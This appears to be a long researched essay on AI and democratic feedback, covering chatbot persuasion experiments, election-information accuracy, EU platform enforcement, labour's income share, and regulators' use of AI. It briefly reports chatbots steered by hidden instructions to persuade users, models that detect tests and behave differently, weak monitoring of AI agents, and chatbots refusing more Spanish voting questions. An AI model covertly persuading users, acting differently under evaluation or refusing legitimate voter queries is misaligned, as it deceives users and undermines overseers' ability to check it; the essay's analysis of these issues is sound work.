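The chatbot rarely had an opening to make the argument, even though the subject was chosen because it touches on work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden group had come across the argument. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to the service, which raised the figure to 60 percent. The views of those who encountered the argument shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People in the hidden group also noticed something, as they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

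This result is good evidence against the fear that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions could swing an election. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures that only about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The result is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company retrained its model to persuade, which they did not test, or in a close race, where one point could matter.

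The two persuasion studies test arguments that a chatbot adds, not information it leaves out. A chatbot can omit a scandal from its news summaries without waiting for a relevant moment in the conversation, and users can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

### What voters get when they ask

In a poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, most often wanted it to summarise the news (44 percent) or check claims (43 percent).

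AI services' answers about elections are unreliable on practical details. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covering 63 close races in the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the testers asked in Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent in English.

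Other tests had mixed results. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI, reports that accuracy is improving, but that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that, in a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments and did better than ordinary search engines.

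These results are compatible, because fact-checkers have usually written about a famous falsehood many times, while the deadline for a postal vote in one county may appear on a single page that changed last month. Chatbots may therefore be weakest on the kind of recent, local detail that Hayek thought no central authority could collect, and new problems usually first appear as details of this kind.

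Shared errors are worse for a democracy than independent ones. Suppose 1,001 voters each have to judge whether a new policy has failed, and each is right 55 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If they all rely on one chatbot that is right 86 percent of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority is wrong 14 percent of the time.

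### Europe's attempt to look inside

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to let regulators inspect these channels. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these services must assess the risks they pose, including to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data.

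The European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid "verified" badge deceived users, that X's public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | December 2020 | |
| Act enters into force | November 2022 | 23 |
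| First large platforms have to comply | August 2023 | 9 |
| Commission opens its case against X | December 2023 | 4 |
| Commission issues preliminary findings | July 2024 | 7 |
| Commission fines X | December 2025 | 17 |
| Commission accepts X's corrective measures | July 2026 | 7 |

In the last step, the EU accepted corrective measures from X 31 months after the case opened, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The dispute was not over. Elon Musk challenged the fine in court with the US government's support, and in September 2026 the EU said it was ready to defend the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

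None of the three breaches behind the fine concerned the most important question, which is how X ranks political posts. Independent researchers had to study that from outside the company. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment because X let users choose between two feeds in 2023, and Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers. The Act's procedure for giving approved researchers access to platforms' internal data started in October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms had to comply with the rest of the Act.

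A company can identify a risk in its assessments without reducing it. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), dated 3 December, reports that fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The Commission opened the case in April 2024. Its findings are still preliminary, and Meta can reply before any decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In November the European Commission (2026) also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok.

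At the end of 2026, the European Commission could demand documents, publish findings and impose fines under the Digital Services Act, but a case took years. The Act also fits chatbots awkwardly, because it came into force two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and its categories describe platforms and search engines.

Some of this delay is worth keeping. An exchange can halt trading in seconds without much danger to anyone's freedom, but a government that could change what people read that quickly could also hide news of its own failures. A platform's right to reply and to go to court protects its users too. This doesn't justify slow access to data, because a researcher who examines a feed doesn't change what anybody sees. Europe could speed up inspection with little loss while keeping the slower process for orders and fines.

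Chatbots are easier to inspect than feeds in one way. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions every week and look for changes. They don't need the company's permission. This works less well if the chatbot remembers its users, because an auditor's new account may get different answers from a long-time customer's.

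### Corrections from below

People can correct misleading information without waiting for regulators. On X, users can write a note correcting a misleading post, and other users rate it. The note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta began replacing its American fact-checkers with a similar system in 2025. No official or company decides what is true, which should appeal to advocates of polycentric governance.

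Requiring agreement between the two sides makes these notes credible but slow. A post can spread widely while raters are still considering the note, and on the most divisive subjects the two sides may never agree. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested avoids the wait by having a language model predict which political posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. That is much faster, but it relies on the model's predictions instead of the judgement of actual Republicans and Democrats.

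AI can also help people check claims. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had. AI's ability to produce relevant facts quickly serves both purposes. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that before a school board election he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI which candidates suited him best. Few voters would have watched the whole video. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to compare a purpose-built tool, VoteMate, with general chatbots on accuracy and neutrality.

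AI may help groups as well as individuals. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that an AI mediator could read the opinions of small groups of British people and draft statements of what each group had in common. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterward. A city could use such a system to hear from thousands of residents instead of the few dozen who attend a meeting. But whoever runs the mediator influences which points the summary includes, so residents would need to be able to see the original comments and reject the draft.

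Distrust also offers some protection, as the reactions to the hidden persuasion show. But people who have learned to distrust recordings may also doubt genuine ones, and a minister caught on video taking a bribe could dismiss it as fake.

### How would anyone know that feedback had failed?

Public feedback has stopped working if conditions that people care about get much worse and their beliefs don't change, or if their beliefs change and the government's actions don't. Measuring the first failure requires comparing what people believe with what has happened. Lax and Phillips measured something close to the second when they compared state policies with majority opinion.

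For example, a survey could ask people every few months whether waiting times at their local hospital had risen or fallen, and researchers could check the answers against the hospital's records. If rises and falls are equally common, each answer carries about 0.53 bits of information when answers are right 90 percent of the time, 0.19 bits when they are right 75 percent of the time, and none when they are right half the time. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that voters whose answers carried no information could steer no better than voters who never observed waiting times at all.

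Such a survey would have to run for many years to be useful, because people misjudged public affairs well before feeds and chatbots existed. In most years since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans have told pollsters that crime was rising, although it mostly fell. A low score today would therefore prove little by itself, but a steady decline as people moved to automated sources would be a serious warning, especially if scores fell fastest among people randomly assigned to use them.

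The public's own response lag needs a separate measure. After a water company reports contamination, researchers could count how many days pass before half the affected households know about it, and repeat this for many such events.

None of the experiments on feeds or chatbots measures either quantity, though the news questions Stray and colleagues asked come fairly close to measuring the first. The large platforms hold much of the data needed to measure the second, because they know when a warning first appeared and how many people in the area saw it. The Commission could ask them to include that figure in their annual risk assessments.

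## Does automation weaken people's leverage?

Voters who know that hospital waits are getting longer still need a way to make the government shorten them. They have leverage if they can withhold something it wants, such as votes, taxes, work or obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them for these things, and that AI will end much of that dependence. No country has automated most of its work, so nobody can test the argument directly. The nearest test comes from governments that have funded themselves for decades from oil, gas or minerals and needed little tax from their citizens.

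### States that live on oil

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. Ross suggested three reasons. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, so people make fewer demands of it. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And a country may grow rich from oil without developing the schooling and skilled jobs that help people to organise.

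Laura Paler tested part of the first reason in Indonesia, in an experiment with nearly 1,900 people (*Keeping the Public Purse*, 2013). She led some to think of their district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought of it as tax money were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) therefore tracks individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in some tests they became more democratic. Many oil states were already autocracies before anyone found oil there.

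Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and got the money themselves. Autocracies with more oil were less likely to become democracies from about 1980, but not before. The reply is convincing because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if he receives the money. The finding is evidence that oil helps autocrats survive, but we can infer much less from it about whether a windfall would undermine an established democracy.

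Norway was already a prosperous democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent, saves the money in a public fund, and aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return. Its democracy has stayed strong. But the fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxing people who work and shop. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can handle a windfall while the state still needs its people, but not whether those institutions would last if that need disappeared.

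In Kuwait, a Gulf monarchy, migrants do most of the private-sector work, while the state employs most working citizens and gives them free health care and help with housing. Employers need the migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them, and the migrants have very little influence. Workers have leverage when they are hard to replace, so a good substitute can weaken them even if their employer never uses it.

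Kuwaiti citizens live comfortably, but they couldn't stop the emir from suspending their parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. That resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep their standard of living but lose political influence.

Payments from a public fund are also insecure in a democracy. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, like other spending. Voters responded in 2018, when Walker abandoned his re-election campaign and a candidate who had promised full dividends won. But the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give. Davidson's proposal to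 give each person a sum to invest would avoid this weakness, since each person would own an asset rather than expect a payment.

### How AI profits differ from oil

Unlike an oilfield, an AI company can move its profits, and to some extent its computers, to a country with lower taxes. In 1985 the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Lien argued that rulers historically had to bargain for revenue with people whose wealth was easy to move, and so gave them more say. If that holds for AI, governments may end up answering to the owners of AI companies. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax, so they could lose revenue from wages without gaining a windfall from AI.

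The comparison with oil may also understate the danger, because AI, unlike oil money, could replace police officers who might refuse an order. But an oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own citizens' spending, whereas AI companies sell to businesses that mostly still depend on household customers.

Rich governments are still far from relying on AI profits for their revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 35 percent of its revenue from payroll taxes and 49 percent from individual income tax, some of which falls on investments. Tax on the profits of all companies brought in about 11 percent. If that tax had raised twice as much and nothing else had changed, it would still have provided only about a fifth of the total. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social contributions supply about half of all tax revenue.

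### What the labour figures measure

US employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production in the country. The share was also below half in 1929, at 49.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, which begins that year. The article is therefore slightly wrong to describe 2026 as on track to be the first year on record in which workers get less than half. The share peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and was 51.9 percent in 2024.

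Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60 percent comes from a different measure, the Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*. This measure also counts some of what self-employed people earn, since part of a self-employed plumber's income is payment for her work. A third measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), leaves out farms, government and households.

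| Measure | Whose labour income it counts | Share of what | Figure (period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Employees | Gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Penn World Table | Employees and the self-employed | GDP | 56.8% (2023) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees and the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |

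About half of the 10.4-percentage-point difference between 60 percent and 49.6 percent comes from switching measures. The Penn figure fell from 60 to 56.8 percent by 2023, which accounts for 3.2 points. The employee-only measure was 51.8 percent that year, so the change of definition accounts for another 5.0. The remaining 2.2 points are the fall in employees' share since 2023.

Even so, labour's share has declined. The Penn figure has been below 60 percent in every year since 2009 except 2020, so the share was already less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure was at its lowest since the series began in 1947.

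### Has AI caused the fall?

Most of the decline in employees' share of income came before AI could do much office work. Their share of gross domestic income fell from 56.6 percent in 2000 to 52.2 percent in 2014. The economists Grossman and Oberfield reviewed the many explanations, including competition from China, weaker unions, ageing populations, industrial robots, and large firms with the market power to raise prices. The effects that researchers have attributed to these causes add up to several times the actual decline.

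Grossman and Oberfield think some of these studies count the same change twice. Cheaper computers may replace clerks and also help big retailers drive out small ones. One researcher attributes the lost wages to automation, while another attributes many of the same losses to market power. They also suspect that economists have been keener to look for forces that lower labour's share than for forces that raise it. They expected the share to recover somewhat and found a small rise by 2020 encouraging, but it has since reached new lows.

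Part of the fall in labour's share may come from how statisticians measure income. Gross income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. AI chips lose value quickly, so a boom in data centres can reduce labour's share of gross income even if no worker loses a job and owners are no better off after replacing their chips. Economists could check this by recalculating the share after subtracting depreciation from income.

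Workers' share of US income fell by more than two percentage points between 2024 and late 2026. The speed of this decline alone isn't evidence that AI caused it, because the share fell by 2.9 points between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who attributes most of the productivity gains behind record profit margins to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) notes that workers' bargaining position has worsened since the labour shortages of the pandemic, and that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay.

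Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr found little evidence in July 2026 that AI had caused job losses across the economy, though it may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations (*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). AI has probably contributed to the latest fall in labour's share of income, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

Labour's share of income is also a poor measure of leverage. Refuse collectors earn a tiny part of a city's income, but when they strike, residents notice within days. A highly paid profession could lose most of its bargaining power before its pay changed, if employers had a machine ready to do the work.

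### Who would receive the profits?

People who lose wages could live on income from capital, as Davidson suggests, but most households own very little. Barr reports that the richest tenth of US households hold 59 percent of wealth, and the poorer half hold less than 3 percent. If AI profits went to households in proportion to their present wealth, the average household in the top tenth would receive about 100 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

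Those figures cover all wealth, including homes. Official statistics don't show who owns AI capital, but ownership of companies is more concentrated than ownership of homes, so the gap is probably wider for AI capital. Who owns AI will matter less if competition makes it cheap. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, as the internet did, and small businesses share the gains, and another in which a few companies dominate and their investors receive most of the income.

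### Influence over individual users

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, looks at a different kind of loss. Its researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' messages. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

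By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she believes false things, makes moral judgements that don't reflect her values, or acts against those values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Forgetting how to steer by the stars, for example, doesn't disempower someone who relies on satellite navigation.

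A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
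| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The last two rows include conversations where the potential was only moderate. The figures in those rows are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, the most common use. At the rate in the first row, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

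These rates depend heavily on the AI classifier. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of the human rating, except where the human chose "severe".

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for leverage because customers can discipline a company only by rejecting products that harm them. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave ratings could explain this.

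The study can't show whether institutions need people less. A clerk who loses her job to software also loses the power to strike, even if she understands what happened and acts on her values throughout. In the study's closest example to politics, which is hypothetical, someone who wants to save a forest has AI draft a comment on a planned development, and the draft misstates his position. If thousands of residents sent such drafts, the council would misread public opinion. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare submissions with what residents believe, which they can't do with chat records alone.

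### Did public concern produce binding decisions?

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the midterm elections in November.

This concern has had some effect on legislation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies supported the block. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws on the most advanced systems. But New York's governor had the maximum fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million before signing. None of the three laws directly slows AI development, though most people in the poll seem to want that.

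Communities have had more effect on data-centre construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects that residents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers need land, electricity and planning permission, and the councillors who grant permission depend on residents' votes.

Strikes have also produced binding rules. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their new contract, which runs until September 2030, protects jobs when ports introduce automated equipment.

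Writers and dockworkers succeeded because employers could not yet replace them, which supports the claim that leverage depends on being needed. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so few others could follow their example. The Senate vote is evidence against this claim, since senators faced no threat of a strike but still responded to pressure from voters and state governments.

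The gap between the polls and the laws doesn't prove that voters have lost influence. People who answer "too fast" may still disagree about every particular bill. Even before AI became a major issue, Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. The Congress elected in November 2026 will not meet until January 2027, so its response to the backlash is still unknown.

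### Indicators for the next decade

Davidson expects labour's share of income to fall, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but they disagree about whether people's influence will fall with it. Tracking labour's share therefore won't settle their disagreement. Useful indicators would compare how much institutions need people with how well those institutions still treat or obey them, preferably across countries that automate at different speeds.

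| What to track | If people lose influence when institutions stop needing them | If ownership and law keep people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue from people's work, and spending on schools and health care | Spending falls in countries where the revenue share falls | Spending holds up |
| Capital income of the poorer half of households | Stays small, or governments cut payments once they no longer need workers | Grows enough to replace lost wages |
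| Limits on AI in union contracts, such as the dockworkers' in 2030 | Weaken at each renewal | Survive, or become law |
| Binding AI laws that two-thirds of voters support through two elections | Fewer pass, and they take longer | As many pass as on other issues |
| Number of police and soldiers needed to enforce an unpopular order | Falls, and governments ignore more protests and court rulings | Falls, but courts and elections still stop such orders |

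## Can oversight bodies use AI without depending on it?

Oversight bodies have many of the same reasons as firms to give work to machines. An agency that can't hire enough people to follow automated markets can buy or build AI to help. This is the most common answer to the worry that regulators lack capacity, and Chile tried a version of it in its state-owned industries in the early 1970s, before modern AI.

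### Project Cybersyn

After Salvador Allende became president in 1970, Chile's government took over companies faster than it could find people to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, asked Stafford Beer for help. Beer, who had built his theory of management on Ashby's law, designed a system called Project Cybersyn. Eden Medina tells its history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

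Factories sent figures such as output, raw materials and worker absences to a computer centre in Santiago by telex, a network of machines that exchanged typed messages. Software called Cyberstride compared each figure with earlier ones and picked out changes that were probably not due to chance. A warning went first to the factory, and to the next level of management only if the factory had not solved the problem within an agreed time, so ministers would see only problems that nobody below them could fix. Beer's team also began work on an economic simulator and built an operations room, where officials in seven swivel chairs could change the charts on the walls by pressing buttons in the armrests.

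In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened the country's food supply. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where it had trucks and goods. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, and participants later said it had helped some 200 loyal trucks keep the capital supplied.

But people wrote and read those messages. The statistical software was still early in development, and the operations room was not ready until after the strike. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The episode is good evidence for the value of fast communication in an emergency, but hardly any evidence about automated oversight.

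By May 1973 Cybersyn covered about 27 percent of the nationalised firms to some degree, and these earned about half of the sector's revenue. Its warnings could be slow. In a 2014 New Yorker essay, Evgeny Morozov describes a cement factory manager who saw a coal shortage coming and travelled to the mine to deal with it. Cybersyn's warning about the shortage reached him several days later.

The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn. No one had shown that its software could find problems before managers did, or that a government could use it to steer an economy. The system measured factory production, but much of Allende's trouble came from inflation and political conflict.

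### What supervisors run in 2026

Supervisors now have far more data than Beer had. Britain's FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, and its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes several tools that help it do so. The table also covers the FCA's plans for AI agents.

| Tool | Status in 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated handling of simple supervisory cases | In use | Time per case cut from up to 4 hours to 6 minutes on average |
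| Intelligence platform that combines over 52 million records | In use | Over 190 scam websites identified for removal |
| Scoring of firms on more than ten kinds of risk | In use for money laundering, spreading to banking, mortgages and insurance | Supports earlier checks on risky firms |
| Generative AI that summarises firms' applications | Tested outside live use | FCA calls the test successful |
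| AI agents as "first responder" to market abuse | Under exploration | None yet |

The first result compares the longest cases under the old method with the average case now, so it overstates the improvement. If the old average was one hour, the work became ten times as fast, not 40 times. Neither figure shows whether the decisions were as good as before. The FCA credits "AI automation", which could mean anything from fixed rules to a language model.

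In 2024 the FCA had firms amend or withdraw almost 20,000 financial promotions that broke its rules, compared with under 600 in 2021. It says new technology helped it find the firms responsible, and software evidently lets it intervene much more often. These figures measure the agency's activity. To judge how well it protects people, we would also need to know how many misleading promotions they still saw.

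The more ambitious tools are mostly plans. The FCA (2026) plans to start using generative AI to review firms' documents for authorisation and supervision during 2026/27. In June its chief executive, Rathi, said the agency was exploring the use of AI agents to monitor wholesale markets, where it has a billion rows of data a day. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) describes a draft speech from October in which he imagined agents that would gather firms' returns and intelligence and point out gaps to staff. People would still judge whether an AI system was manipulating a market. The draft gave no timetable.

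Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports similar plans at the American futures regulator. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies are using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. The article covers the National Futures Association, which polices US derivatives firms, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). According to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*, ESMA's executive director and her counterpart at the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority discussed the obstacles to changing supervisors' methods.

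### Small agencies, large firms

The FCA has roughly 5,000 staff. The FCA group's operating costs were £826.1 million in 2025/26, and it put over £190 million into data and technology that year. JPMorgan Chase has more than 320,000 employees and a 2026 technology budget of about $19.8 billion, according to its *Investor Reports*. At $1.33 to the pound, that budget is about 18 times the FCA group's operating costs and nearly 80 times what it put into data and technology.

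The comparison exaggerates the FCA's disadvantage, because JPMorgan's budget also pays for cash machines and office computers around the world, and checking work usually costs less than doing it. But the bank is only one of the firms the FCA watches. The government also plans to add about 60,000 legal, accountancy and trust businesses to the FCA's anti-money-laundering supervision, in stages from late 2028 to 2030. If the FCA's total spending didn't rise, its spending per firm would fall from about £23,000 to under £9,000. The new firms will presumably pay fees, so the fall should be smaller.

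PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that staff alone can't cover such an increase, and that the FCA will need software to read filings and rank risks. That seems right, because refusing to use AI would leave most of these firms with very little supervision.

### Who checks the output?

Even when software reads everything, people still have to act on what it finds. Suppose an AI agent flagged one in every million rows of the FCA's market data, producing 1,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours a day, or the work of 22 people. If the agent flagged one row in 100,000, the job would take more than 200 people. An agency with that many alerts will be tempted to let staff glance at each one, or to have a second AI system decide which ones they see.

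People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch instruments during a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it missed.

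Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

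Reviewers judge an AI tool's output better when they have information the tool lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores for some of the families that callers had reported. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Staff could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records. A regulator's employee who reads only an AI summary of an application has nothing to compare it with, so tools that summarise documents need a different safeguard from tools that score cases.

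In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they reassure the public about flawed tools and let agencies blame front-line staff for the results. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that people can oversee each tool effectively before they adopt it. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the tool. This would slow adoption, but it would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the tool and can run the tests.

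Such tests become harder as AI improves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but the program is only slightly better than untrained volunteers, so anyone with statistical training could assess it if the method were disclosed. At the other end are the most capable models, some of which can detect tests and behave differently during them. Rost argues that disclosure no longer solves the problem for these models. One person assigned all the ratings in the study. The most capable systems in it also have some of the weakest rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether capability or weak rules cause the problem. Even the companies that build these systems can struggle to monitor them. In 2026, outside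 testers found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefits. Some lost their homes. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which applications officials would check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials who reviewed a flagged application received no explanation of why the system had flagged it.

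The software was only part of the cause. The tax authority interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even after small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. Officials had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. A better algorithm would have selected different families for the same harsh treatment.

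The parents had human reviewers and a right of appeal, but for years neither stopped the harm. A lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL eventually exposed it. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

### What Article 14 asks for

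Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to make human review more than a formality. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions the need to stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the right training and authority.

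The European Commission proposed postponing the article along with other high-risk rules, so it may not apply to decisions about public benefits until December 2027.

Article 14 would cover a system like the Dutch one, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. But it generally wouldn't cover a tool that picks suspicious trades for investigators to examine, so much of what financial supervisors use is outside its scope. The Act also doesn't bind the FCA or American agencies in their own countries.

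A 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues offers some evidence on whether the article's remedies work. Training people to recognise automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed events that the computer did not flag. People working in pairs missed as many events as people working alone. The Act's rule for biometric matches may work better because it requires two separate checks. In market surveillance, the more worrying error is missing a trade that the software never flags, and neither awareness of bias nor a second reviewer does much to prevent that.

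### The same few suppliers

Even a capable reviewer can't help much if the tool stops working, or if many institutions' tools fail in the same way. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) found that EU financial firms develop 43 percent of their AI models in-house, but 81 percent of generative AI uses rely on commercial models. Only 8 percent of the outside suppliers that firms named are legally based in the EU. France's market regulator, the AMF (2026), also found a strong dependence on a few non-European companies.

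Having several suppliers protects a firm less than it seems to. In ESMA's survey, 69 percent of firms listed a second supplier and 41 percent a third. But DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from Dubai's financial regulator, warns that a firm's direct suppliers may all depend on the same underlying models or infrastructure. A bank that switches suppliers during an outage may find that both are down. EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), a joint warning from the EU's financial supervisors, adds that attackers could use AI to exploit such single points of failure.

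Supervisors buy AI from the same market as the firms they oversee. The FCA is developing its authorisation tool internally, which gives it control over the design, but a tool built in-house can still run on an outside company's model or cloud service. Rathi tells firms to map their dependence on model providers, and the advice also applies to his own agency. If the FCA and a bank use the same model to look for market abuse, both may miss the same trades. A regulator could also become reluctant to act against a company whose model it needs every day.

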